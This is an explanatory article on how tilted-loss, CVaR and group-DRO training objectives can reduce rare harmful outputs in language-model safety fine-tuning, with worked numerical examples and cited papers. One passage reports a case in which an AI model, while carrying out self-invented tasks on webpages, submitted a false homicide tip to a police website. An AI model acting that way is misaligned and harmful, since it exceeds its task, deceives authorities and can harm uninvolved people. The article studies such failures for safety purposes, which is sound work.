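# Tail-weighted training objectives and rare harmful behaviours in fine-tuning

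## What is a rare harmful behaviour, and how does fine-tuning try to remove it?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and samples one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset to change how it responds. Safety fine-tuning aims to stop harmful outputs, such as abuse aimed at the user or instructions for making a poisonous gas.

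A model usually produces a given harmful output only some of the time, because it samples its responses and users send it many different prompts. A *rare harmful behaviour* is a harmful output that a model seldom produces, either because few prompts trigger it or because it has a low probability on any one prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning scores the model by its average performance over the training data, and a model can do well on average while still failing badly in a few cases. As a remedy, researchers have proposed *tail-weighted objectives*, which are training objectives that give the worst cases more weight than the average does.

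### Losses and their average

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is on one example, and that number is the per-example loss. In the simplest setting an example is a prompt together with the answer that the developer wants, and the loss is the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The answer is a string of tokens, so its probability is a product and the loss is a sum with one term per token:

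loss = − Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the answer)

If the wanted answer is a single token, such as "No", and the model gives it a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.001 it is 6.9. The loss is zero only when the probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For longer answers, the loss is summed over more tokens, so many developers divide it by the number of tokens. This changes which examples have the highest losses, which matters when the training objective focuses on those examples.

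A training set holds thousands of examples or more, and training tries to reduce a single number computed from them, usually the *mean loss*, which is the average of the per-example losses. Statisticians call minimising it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The training program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, averages their losses, and makes the small change to the model's parameters that would lower that average fastest.

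### Three ways to fine-tune for safety

*Supervised fine-tuning* applies this recipe directly. Developers collect prompts, including some that are likely to draw harmful replies, write or select a safe answer to each, and minimise the mean cross-entropy on those answers. Raising the probability of the safe answer takes probability away from all other answers, including harmful ones, but no term in the loss refers to any particular harmful answer. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning as a first stage. For example, in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on positive film reviews and non-toxic comments.

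*Reinforcement learning from a reward model* replaces the fixed answers with a score. In the standard procedure, which Chaudhary and colleagues set out, the model that comes out of supervised fine-tuning writes two answers to the same prompt and human annotators mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score r such that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. The formula that links the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

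P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. An answer that leads by two points has an 88% probability. The reward model also has a per-example loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

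Once the reward model is trained, the language model samples answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. Each update then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, so a low reward corresponds to a high loss. Training still maximises an average, the expected reward over prompts and sampled responses.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that optimises it hard can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, the *reference model*, and charge the new model for moving away from it:

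maximise: average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for the response and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Chaudhary and colleagues raise β during training when the divergence is above a target and lower it when the divergence is below. With the settings they describe, β changes by at most 2% at each update.

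For any one prompt, the best possible solution to the KL-penalised problem above makes the new model's probability for a response proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward / β). Even when training works perfectly, a low reward therefore makes a harmful response less likely but not impossible. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 100 tries, the reward model scores harmful replies two points below safe ones, and β is 0.5. The odds of a harmful reply then fall by a factor of e⁴, about 55, to roughly one in 5,400. A smaller β or a wider gap in reward would push the rate lower, though still not to zero.

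*Preference optimisation* uses the same comparisons but does without a separate reward model. Its best-known version, direct preference optimisation, runs the formula for the best solution backwards. If that solution is the reference probability times exp(reward / β), then the reward of an answer must equal β × log(model probability / reference probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and gives a loss for each pair of answers:

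loss = − log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

The log-ratio is log(model probability / reference probability), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. In safety data, the preferred answer is the safe one and the rejected answer is the harmful one, so this loss, unlike that of supervised fine-tuning, depends directly on the probability of a specific harmful text. The reference model is part of the loss itself, and β again controls how far the new model can move from it. Developers minimise the mean loss over all pairs.

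### Three kinds of rarity

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the probability that a response sampled for that prompt shows a given harmful behaviour. The model's overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the prompts that users send. Very different distributions of elicitation probability across prompts can produce the same low average, such as one harmful response in 100,000.

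A model may fail often on a few prompts. For example, one peculiar phrasing of a question about household cleaners might draw instructions for making chlorine gas nine times out of ten, while every other prompt is safe. If one prompt in 90,000 uses that phrasing, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues measure this kind of failure by its "behaviour frequency", the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

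Alternatively, many prompts may each fail with low probability. For example, any request, whether for a recipe or a cover letter, might carry a one in 100,000 chance of an abusive reply. A developer who reruns a prompt that failed will almost certainly get a harmless answer. The probability of at least one failure in n responses is 1 minus the product of each response's chance of being harmless, which comes to 63% for 100,000 such requests. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They also found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. This was true even of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, which the model refused in most samples.

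Harmful responses may also be concentrated in one small group of inputs. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 is in a language that the safety data barely cover, and the model responds harmfully to 5% of those prompts. The overall rate is again one in 100,000. No single prompt in the group has to produce harmful responses often. The failures share a feature that someone could have identified in advance, and the average for that language alone would reveal a problem that the overall average hides.

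The boundaries between these cases are not sharp, since a group can have a bad average because the model does very badly on a few prompts. The distinction is still useful because it determines where training could detect the failure. The peculiar phrasing appears as a training example with a high loss, if it is in the data. An abusive reply to a recipe request may leave no trace in a fixed set of prompts and safe answers, and it appears only if the model generates a great many responses. The weak language appears as a high average loss for its group, but only if someone has recorded which language each example is in.

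### Why rarity does not make a failure negligible

A service that fails once in 100,000 responses is safe 99.999% of the time, but at ten million responses a day it produces 100 harmful ones daily, or 36,500 a year. Jones and colleagues put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, and at one billion the same rate gives 10,000 harmful responses daily. If a developer cuts the failure rate tenfold while traffic grows tenfold, the number of failures stays the same. At one failure in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts, a typical size for an evaluation, would show no failures about 99 times out of 100.

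How much those 100 responses matter depends on what they contain. For a service of that size, 100 rude replies a day is a nuisance. Jones and colleagues point out that for the most serious harms, a single failure can be catastrophic. No fixed rate is therefore low enough to ignore without considering severity.

Some language models now act on websites as well as answering questions, so one bad output can reach people who never used the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026, the model came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description.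 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length, says Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only in October and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Neither news account gives the number of runs that ended harmlessly, so this example of a rare failure doesn't show how often such failures occur. The gap in the instructions may also have contributed as much as the model's training did.

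### The question

Some of the worst cases in the data will be bad data, whatever the fine-tuning method. *Label noise* means wrong labels in the training data, such as an annotator's "safe" label on a harmful answer. An *outlier* is an example with an unusually high loss, whether mislabelled, garbled or merely atypical.

A developer who knows of a rare failure can try to collect more examples of it. Using a tail-weighted objective takes less work, because it keeps the same data and replaces the plain average of the losses with a rule that gives more weight to the worst examples, responses or groups. The main objectives of this kind are tilted losses, conditional value at risk (CVaR) and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The question is whether, with the same data, they remove rare failures more reliably than minimising the mean.

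## Why can training on the average loss leave rare failures in place?

In a mean loss, good results on many easy examples can offset bad results on a few. Training also corrects a failure more slowly as it becomes rarer. But with enough data, training and capacity, minimising the mean would also fix the rare failures, so the case for other objectives depends on what happens when data, training or capacity is limited.

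### A low mean permits bad exceptions

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on a new task and wants it to stay as safe as it was. For each safety example they measure the *degradation*, which is the loss under the fine-tuned model minus the loss under the reference model. A degradation of 1 means that the probability of the safe answer has fallen by a factor of e, about 2.7. A common safeguard is to keep the average degradation below some limit μ. Their Proposition 2.1 concerns the fraction of examples that can still degrade by more than a threshold τ:

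For any μ > 0, τ > μ and α between 0 and 1 with ατ < μ, there is a nonnegative random variable Z with E[Z] ≤ μ and P(Z > τ) ≥ α.

The proof builds such a Z, which takes a value a little above τ with probability α and is zero otherwise. With μ = 0.1, τ = 1 and α = 0.05, ατ is 0.05, half the permitted mean, so 5% of the examples can degrade by as much as 2 while the other 95% don't change. A degradation of 2 cuts the probability of the safe answer by a factor of 7.4, for instance from 0.9 to 0.12. In a safety set of 5,000 examples, the size Entesari and Fazlyab use in their experiments, 5% is 250 examples.

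A limit on the mean gives some protection, but it is weak for rare failures. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean μ can exceed τ at most a fraction μ/τ of the time, which is 10% here. A developer who controls only the mean would have to hold it at 0.00001 to guarantee that at most one example in 100,000 degrades by more than 1.

The same average allows larger failures if fine-tuning improves the model on some safety examples. Proposition 2.1 assumes that no degradation is negative, but the usual average counts improvements as negative degradations, which offset the failures. If 95% of the examples improved by 0.1 each, the remaining 5% could degrade by 3.9 each and the mean would still be 0.1. The probability of a safe answer on those 5% could then fall from 0.9 to 0.018.

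Entesari and Fazlyab prove that this pattern is possible, but their proof doesn't show that fine-tuning often produces it. They propose replacing the limit on the mean with a chance constraint, which limits the fraction of examples past the threshold. Their argument also applies to a mean that only has to stay under a limit. Ordinary training keeps lowering the mean, so it matters how quickly a rare failure shrinks as training continues.

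### The learning signal fades as a failure becomes rare

Suppose that on some prompt a model gives a harmful answer with probability p and a safe one otherwise. Let a single adjustable number z, the logit, determine this probability through p = σ(z), and let the loss be −log(1 − p), the cross-entropy for avoiding the harmful answer. The slope of the loss in z is then very simple:

d/dz [−log(1 − p)] = p

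Gradient descent lowers z at a speed equal to this slope. If s stands for training time (the number of steps times the step size), then dz/ds = −p. A change in z changes p at the rate p(1 − p), so

dp/ds = −p²(1 − p), and therefore d(1/p)/ds = 1 − p.

For small p the right-hand side is close to 1, so 1/p grows by about one per unit of training time. Starting from p₀, the failure rate is approximately

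p(s) ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + s)

Halving a failure rate of 1 in 10 takes about 10 units of training time, while halving a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,000. Each tenfold cut takes ten times as long as the one before. The failure rate keeps falling, but a developer with a fixed training budget soon sees little further improvement.

The failure rate falls even more slowly on rare prompts. If a prompt makes up a fraction q of the training data, averaging multiplies the slope of its loss by q, so 1/p grows by only q per unit of time. For a prompt that makes up 1 in 5,000 training examples, halving a 1-in-10 failure rate takes about 50,000 units. This calculation assumes the prompt has its own logit. In a real network, all prompts share parameters, so training on similar prompts may well lower the failure rate faster.

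Policy gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, have the same problem. If a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one 0, the expected reward is 1 − p, and its slope in z has size p(1 − p). For small p this is again about p, so p again decays as 1/s. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general rule that the update to each outcome is multiplied by that outcome's own probability. The paper addresses the loss of variety among good outputs, which happens because rare ones get little reinforcement, but the same factor also weakens the correction of rare bad outputs.

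Published convergence rates agree with the simple calculation. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied models that have a separate logit for every possible action and are trained on the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. They proved that the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and that it can't shrink faster. With a learning rate of at most 1, the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap in reward between the best action and the next best. In the example above, Δ is 1 and the shortfall is p itself, so reaching a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes at least about 17,000 updates on that one prompt.

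The slow rate is partly due to the fixed step size. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that this rate holds for any constant step size, and that a suitable adaptive step size makes the shortfall shrink by a constant factor at each update. This benefit doesn't automatically carry over to language models. Their usual optimiser, Adam, does rescale its steps, but Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a weak signal still contributes almost nothing next to the others.

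Policy gradient also has little effect on a prompt that nearly always draws a harmful response, because the slope p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 1 as well as when it is close to 0. Razin and colleagues proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes as the standard deviation of its reward goes to zero, however poor the average reward is. In a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, they found that three contained many prompts with low average reward and little variation, and that reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. They didn't test harmful behaviour, but a peculiar phrasing that almost always triggers a failure would be a prompt of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning works better on such prompts because the slope of −log(1 − p) is largest when the model fails most. On some of the datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on 1% of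 the prompts reached 96% of the reward that it reached after supervised fine-tuning on all of them.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", using a toxicity classifier for the reward. They limited the output to two tokens so that they could calculate the exact probability of any output containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A variant that deliberately sought out low-reward outputs brought it much lower. The average reward was nearly the same for every method, so a developer watching only the average would have missed this difference. The experiment illustrates the mechanism, but with one prompt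 and two-token outputs it can't tell us how large the effect would be in a deployed model.

### The defence of the mean

Suppose the model can fit every example, meaning that one setting of its parameters brings all the losses to their minimum together. The mean loss then reaches its lowest value only when every individual loss is at its minimum, which also minimises the maximum loss. Any bad exceptions that remain are there because training hasn't yet fully minimised the mean, not because the mean is the wrong objective. Reweighting the examples doesn't change the solution, provided that every example keeps some positive weight.

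Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the corresponding argument for reinforcement learning in which each response is either right or wrong. They show that several popular algorithms maximise the average, over prompts, of h(t), where t is the probability of a correct response and h is an increasing function. For REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, h(t) is t. For rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct responses, h(t) is close to log t. For group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to one prompt and divides by the spread of their rewards, h(t) is roughly the arcsine of √t. If the model is expressive enough, putting all the probability on correct responses maximises all of these objectives. Davis and Recht "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity",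 which gives the plain average of t.

They do accept that h can affect the course of training, and for a rare failure the effect can be large. With the arcsine form, the slope in z is about √p instead of p. Halving a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 26 units of training time, compared with about 1,000 for the plain average, so algorithms that share an optimum can differ about fortyfold in how quickly they approach it. These figures assume a very large group of responses to each prompt. In a group of 16, a failure much rarer than 1 in 16 usually doesn't appear, and the group then gives no signal. When one does appear, GRPO weights it about four times as heavily as REINFORCE would, so the failure rate again falls as 1/s, about four times faster than under REINFORCE.

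The KL penalty might seem to protect rare failures, but at the optimum it doesn't single them out. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard proof. Write J(q) for the KL-penalised reward of a model q, and p* for the solution given earlier, proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward / β). With Z for the constant that makes p* sum to one, the objective rearranges to

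J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*. So p* is the unique optimum. If harmful responses score Δ lower than safe ones, the odds of a harmful response at that optimum are

new odds = reference odds × exp(−Δ/β)

The starting rate affects only the reference odds, and the factor exp(−Δ/β) is the same for common and rare failures. With the earlier values, Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, a rate of 1 in 10 falls to about 1 in 490, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 1 in 54,500. The rarity of a prompt doesn't matter at the optimum either. As the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* shows, the objective is an average of separate problems, one for each prompt, and an unrestricted model can solve each one independently.

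Removing a rare failure also requires only a small change from the reference model. Dymetman calculates that a model which dropped every bad output and kept all its other relative probabilities would have a KL divergence of −log(1 − p₀) from the reference model, or about 0.001 for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Training still approaches the optimum slowly, because the slope of the penalised objective has the same factor of p. Mei and colleagues found that a related penalty, on low entropy, makes the error shrink by a constant factor per update. But the factor they can guarantee depends on the smallest probability that the model gives to any action, so it is very close to 1 when one action is very rare.

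Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, list three reasons why minimising the average loss is more popular than minimising the maximum: the average is convenient to minimise from a few examples at a time, people often argue that a very low training loss won't help on new data, and the maximum is sensitive to outliers. They dispute the second reason, and prove that in some situations better training accuracy is crucial for good performance on unseen examples.

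### What reweighting could fix

If minimising the average loss gives the right solution for a model that can fit every example, any rare failures left after real training must come from too few updates, too few samples, conflicting training goals, or a model that can't fit every example.

Reweighting is most clearly useful when training is too short. If an objective multiplied a harmful response's contribution by 1/p, the slope in z would stay near 1, and the failure rate would halve about every 0.7 units of training time, however rare failures had become. No practical objective does exactly this, but giving more weight to bad cases has some of the same effect.

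Tail weighting helps only if it gives more weight to the right cases. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 responses, the loss for that prompt is −log(0.999), or about 0.001, which would be among the lowest in the training set. A rule that selects the examples with the highest losses would therefore miss it. The harmful response has a low reward, however, so a rule that gives more weight to the worst sampled responses could catch it.

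Limited capacity affects the solution that training reaches as well as its speed. Suppose 99 ordinary requests and one dangerous request look identical to the model, so it must refuse all of them with the same probability r. The loss is −log(1 − r) on each ordinary request and −log r on the dangerous one. The mean loss is lowest at r = 0.01, where the model nearly always complies with the dangerous request and has a loss of 4.6 on it. The maximum loss is lowest at r = 0.5, where every loss is 0.69. Tail weighting here makes the model refuse the dangerous request more often, but it also makes the model refuse half of the ordinary ones and raises the mean loss from 0.06 to 0.69. A model that could tell the requests apart could refuse only the dangerous one, so better data or a larger model might be the better remedy.

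Lowering β to give the reward more weight can make the outputs of a model with limited capacity less varied. Dymetman trained a tiny model on sequences of three symbols, which were valid if the first and last symbols matched. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before, so it couldn't represent this rule properly. As β fell, the share of valid outputs rose towards 100%, but the model achieved this by repeating itself. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. A developer who lowers β to remove the last harmful responses could therefore also lose much of the variety in harmless ones.

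Training goals can also conflict even when the model has ample capacity. If the data for a new task contain harmful answers to the same requests that the safety data train the model to refuse, no model can fit both. The compromise then depends on how the loss weights the examples. Giving more weight to the safety examples on which the model has degraded most could well prevent the pattern in Proposition 2.1, but the model would learn less of the new task.

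Reweighting helps least with the problem of too few samples. The calculations above use exact gradients, so even a very rare response slightly influences every step. In practice, the model learns from sampled responses, and a batch of 1,000, like a test of that size, will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses. If the batch does include the failure, a large weight increases its effect on training, but the resulting updates are infrequent and very large. Reweighting has no effect on a failure that isn't in the batch, so the developer has to find the failure first.

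## How do tilted, CVaR and group-DRO objectives weight the worst cases?

Once a failure is in the training data, its effect depends on the weight the objective gives it. Training computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that example's loss fastest. It then moves the parameters against a weighted average of these gradients. The mean loss weights every example equally, while tilted losses, CVaR and group DRO use different rules to give more weight to high-loss examples or groups.

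Suppose a safety set has 100 examples. On 95 of them the loss is 0.1, so the model gives the safe answer a probability of about 0.90. On the other five the loss is 3.0, so the probability is about 0.05. The mean loss is 0.245. The mean weights all examples equally, so the five failing examples get 5% of the weight.

In the one-logit model of the previous section, the slope of an example's loss is the probability of a harmful answer, which is 0.95 for each of the five failing examples and 0.095 for each of the others. Even under the mean, those five therefore supply about a third of the total gradient on the logits, though they are only 5% of the examples. Cross-entropy already gives hard examples more influence, and a tail-weighted objective adds to that.

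### The tilted loss

The tilted loss averages the exponentials of the losses, then takes a logarithm to get back to the original scale:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log[ (1/N) × Σ exp(t × loss_i) ]

Here N is the number of examples and t, the tilt, is a number that the developer chooses. Statisticians and information theorists had long used formulas of this kind when Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed it as a general training objective for machine learning. Differentiating the formula gives the weight on each example's gradient:

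w_i = exp(t × loss_i) / Σ_j exp(t × loss_j)

At t = 1, each failing example in the set of 100 has e^2.9, or about 18, times the weight of an easy one, and the five together have 49% of the total weight. At t = 2 they have 95%. Because relative weight grows exponentially with the gap in loss, a modest tilt can give even a very rare failure a large share. If only one example in 5,000 had a loss of 3.0 and the rest had 0.1, its share would be 0.02% under the mean, 6% at t = 2 and 55% at t = 3.

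As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the mean. For small t it is close to the mean plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so a small positive t penalises uneven performance. As t grows, the tilted loss approaches the maximum loss, which is 3.0 in the example. A negative t gives high losses less weight, and at t = −1 the five failures would have only 0.3% of the weight.

Li and colleagues proved that, as t rises from zero, the trained model's maximum loss never goes up and its average loss never goes down. Their proof of this trade-off between worst-case and average performance covers generalised linear models, which include logistic regression but not neural networks.

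The right value of t depends on the scale of the losses, since doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling t. For answers of 50 tokens, t = 1 applied to the loss per token gives the same weights as t = 0.02 applied to the summed loss. A value of t from one paper is therefore of little use in another. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, searched values from 0.1 to 200 for some applications and chose among them using held-out data.

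The weight on the failing examples also shrinks as their losses fall. Suppose training with t = 2 brings the five failing losses down from 3.0 to 1.0 while the others stay at 0.1. The five examples' share of the weight drops from 95% to 24%, although the model still gives the safe answer a probability of only 0.37 on them. A developer who wants to keep their share high would have to raise t during training.

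With a small dataset, the training program can compute every loss, work out the weights from the formula and take a step. For larger ones, Li and colleagues use small batches and a running estimate R of the tilted loss over the whole dataset:

1. Draw a batch and compute each example's loss and gradient.
2. Compute the tilted loss of the batch and blend it into R, by replacing exp(t × R) with (1 − λ) × exp(t × R) + λ × exp(t × batch tilted loss), where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
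3. Multiply each gradient by exp(t × (loss − R)).
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move the parameters against the result.

The program needs the running estimate because a batch of ten from the set of 100 contains none of the five failures 58% of the time. If it normalised the weights within each batch instead, it would take a full-sized step on easy examples whenever the failures were absent. At t = 1, R should be near 0.72, so step 3 multiplies an easy example's gradient by 0.54 and a failing example's by 9.8, regardless of what else is in the batch.

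### CVaR and its threshold

CVaR at risk level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. In the set of 100, the worst 5% are the five failures, so at α = 5% the CVaR is 3.0 and the failures get all the weight. At α = 10%, the tail also includes five easy examples, so the CVaR falls to 1.55 and the failures get half the weight. CVaR equals the mean loss at α = 100% and approaches the maximum loss as α approaches zero.

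CVaR gives every example inside the tail a weight of 1/(αN), however high its loss is. This is 1/α times the example's weight in the mean, and is the largest increase CVaR allows. For a failure that makes up one example in 5,000, α = 5% raises the share from 0.02% to at most 0.4%. Giving that one example all the weight would require α = 0.02%. The tilted loss has no such fixed cap, but it gives a rare failure a large share only if its loss is far above the others. CVaR depends only on which losses are highest, so multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves its weights unchanged.

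Computing the CVaR directly means ranking the whole dataset again after every update. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this while working on financial portfolios. They introduced an adjustable threshold η and showed that

CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(loss − η, 0) ]

(Their formulas use β for what is here 1 − α.) Raising η slightly increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of losses above η, divided by α. The two changes cancel when the share above η equals α, which puts the threshold at the edge of the tail. For the set of 100 at α = 10%, the bracket equals 2.45 at η = 0, falls to its minimum of 1.55 at η = 0.1, which is the CVaR computed above, and rises to 2.0 at η = 1. The lowest threshold that attains the minimum is the *value at risk* (VaR), the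 smallest number that at most a fraction α of the losses exceed.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that minimising the bracket over the model and η together gives the same model as minimising the CVaR itself. The training program can therefore adjust both as it goes:

1. Draw a batch and compute each example's loss.
2. Multiply the gradient of every example with a loss above η by 1/α, and all other gradients by zero. Average them and move the parameters against the result.
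3. Raise η if more than a fraction α of the batch had losses above it, and lower η if fewer did.

A second method, from Levy, Carmon and colleagues' *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), avoids η by ranking the losses within each batch and averaging the gradients of the worst fraction α. This slightly underestimates the CVaR on average because a small batch often lacks the most extreme cases. In a batch of ten with α = 5%, the tail would contain only half an example, so the single worst example gets all the weight, and more often than not that example is outside the worst 5% of the full dataset.

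Unlike tilting, CVaR also keeps the same total weight on the worst cases as their losses fall. If the five failing losses drop to 1.0, they are still the worst 5% and still have all the weight. The other 95 have none, and changes in their losses don't affect the objective until one becomes bad enough to enter the tail.

### Group DRO and its multiplicative weights

For group DRO, someone must first sort the training examples into groups. The objective is then the average loss of the worst group:

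group-DRO loss = maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that works on one example at a time. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights always sum to one:

1. Pick a group at random, then an example from that group, and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(γ × loss), where γ is a small step size.
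3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move the parameters against the example's gradient, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose the five failures form one group and the 95 easy examples another. Both groups start with a weight of 50%, so the failures already have ten times the weight they have in the mean. If the losses stayed the same and γ were 0.01, the failing group would have 95% of the weight after 100 draws from each group. In real training, the failing group's loss would be falling during those draws, and if it fell below the other group's loss, the weight would begin to move back.

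After many steps, a group's weight is proportional to exp(γ × the sum of the losses drawn from it). The tilted loss uses the same exponential weighting, but with an example's current loss instead of a group's accumulated losses. Li and colleagues also note that averaging the losses within each group and tilting only across groups gives an objective that approaches group DRO as t grows.

The weight that group DRO gives to failures depends on how the examples are grouped. If the 100 examples fall into five groups of 20 with one failure in each, every group has an average loss of 0.245, and the failures get 5% of the weight whatever the group weights are. With ten groups of ten, of which five contain one failure each, the affected groups average 0.39 and the others 0.1. Group DRO can then put all the weight on the affected groups, but nine in ten of their examples are easy, so the failures get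 at most 10%. Putting all the examples in a single group gives the mean loss, and putting each example in its own group gives the maximum loss.

The per-example loss can be of any kind. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the direct preference optimisation loss and adds a description of the group to each prompt. One version of its algorithm draws preference pairs from the pooled data, where large groups come up more often. To compensate, it scales both updates by N/N_g, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group, which is 20 for a group with five of every 100 examples.

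Choosing the group weights once, for example by duplicating the rare examples, doesn't always give the same result as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, so that any local minimum is also a global one, the group-DRO solution also minimises the loss under some set of fixed weights. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and without convexity such weights may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points and one parameter, the group-DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising under any fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

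### A worst case over reweightings

The tilted, CVaR and group-DRO objectives can each be written as the largest possible value of the weighted average Σ q_i × loss_i, where the weights q_i sum to one. Training then looks for the model that makes this worst case smallest, which is the general form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The objectives differ in the weights they permit.

For CVaR, no q_i may exceed 1/(αN). The largest weighted average under this cap comes from putting as much weight as it allows on the highest losses, which gives the average over the worst fraction α. For group DRO, the weights may be any mixture of the groups, with equal weights inside each group. For the tilted loss with a positive t, all weights are allowed, but there is a charge for making them uneven:

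tilted loss = maximum over q of [ Σ q_i × loss_i − (1/t) × KL(q ‖ equal weights) ]

In the set of 100 at t = 1, equal weights incur no penalty and give 0.245. Putting all the weight on the five failures gives an average loss of 3.0, but the penalty is log 20, almost exactly 3.0, so the average minus the penalty is close to zero. This difference is largest when the failures get 49% of the weight. The weighted average is then 1.52 and the penalty is 0.80, which gives the tilted loss of 0.72.

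| Objective | Value on the 100 examples | Weight on the five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.245 | 5% |
| Tilted, t = 0.1 | 0.27 | 7% |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 0.72 | 49% |
| Tilted, t = 2 | 1.53 | 95% |
| Tilted, t = 10 | 2.70 | almost 100% |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 0.825 | 25% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 1.55 | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 3.0 | 100% |
| Group DRO, failures in a group of their own | 3.0 | 100% |
| Group DRO, ten groups, one failure in each of five | 0.39 | 10% |
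| Group DRO, five groups, one failure in each | 0.245 | 5% |

All these weights depend only on the losses and the grouping, so five mislabelled examples with a loss of 3.0 would get as much weight as five real failures.

### From a chance constraint to the tilted loss

The chance constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab limits the number of bad cases directly: at most a fraction α of the safety examples may degrade by more than τ. Gradient descent can't use such a count, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it the same. They therefore replace the count with a smooth quantity that is never smaller. For any positive t, exp(t × (degradation − τ)) is greater than 1 when the degradation exceeds τ, and it is positive otherwise. The chance constraint must then hold whenever

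average of exp(t × (degradation − τ)) ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by t turns this into a limit on the tilted loss, with degradations in place of losses:

tilted loss of the degradations ≤ τ − (1/t) × log(1/α)

The same reasoning gives the Chernoff bound, a standard tool in probability theory for showing that large deviations are rare. It also implies that if the tilted loss is low enough, at most a chosen fraction of the training examples fail.

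The guarantee is conservative. If the 100 losses are treated as degradations, with τ = 1 and α = 5%, the chance constraint already holds because exactly 5% of the examples exceed τ. With t = 5, however, the exponential version holds only once the losses on the five failures fall from 3.0 to about 0.95, which leaves no example above τ.

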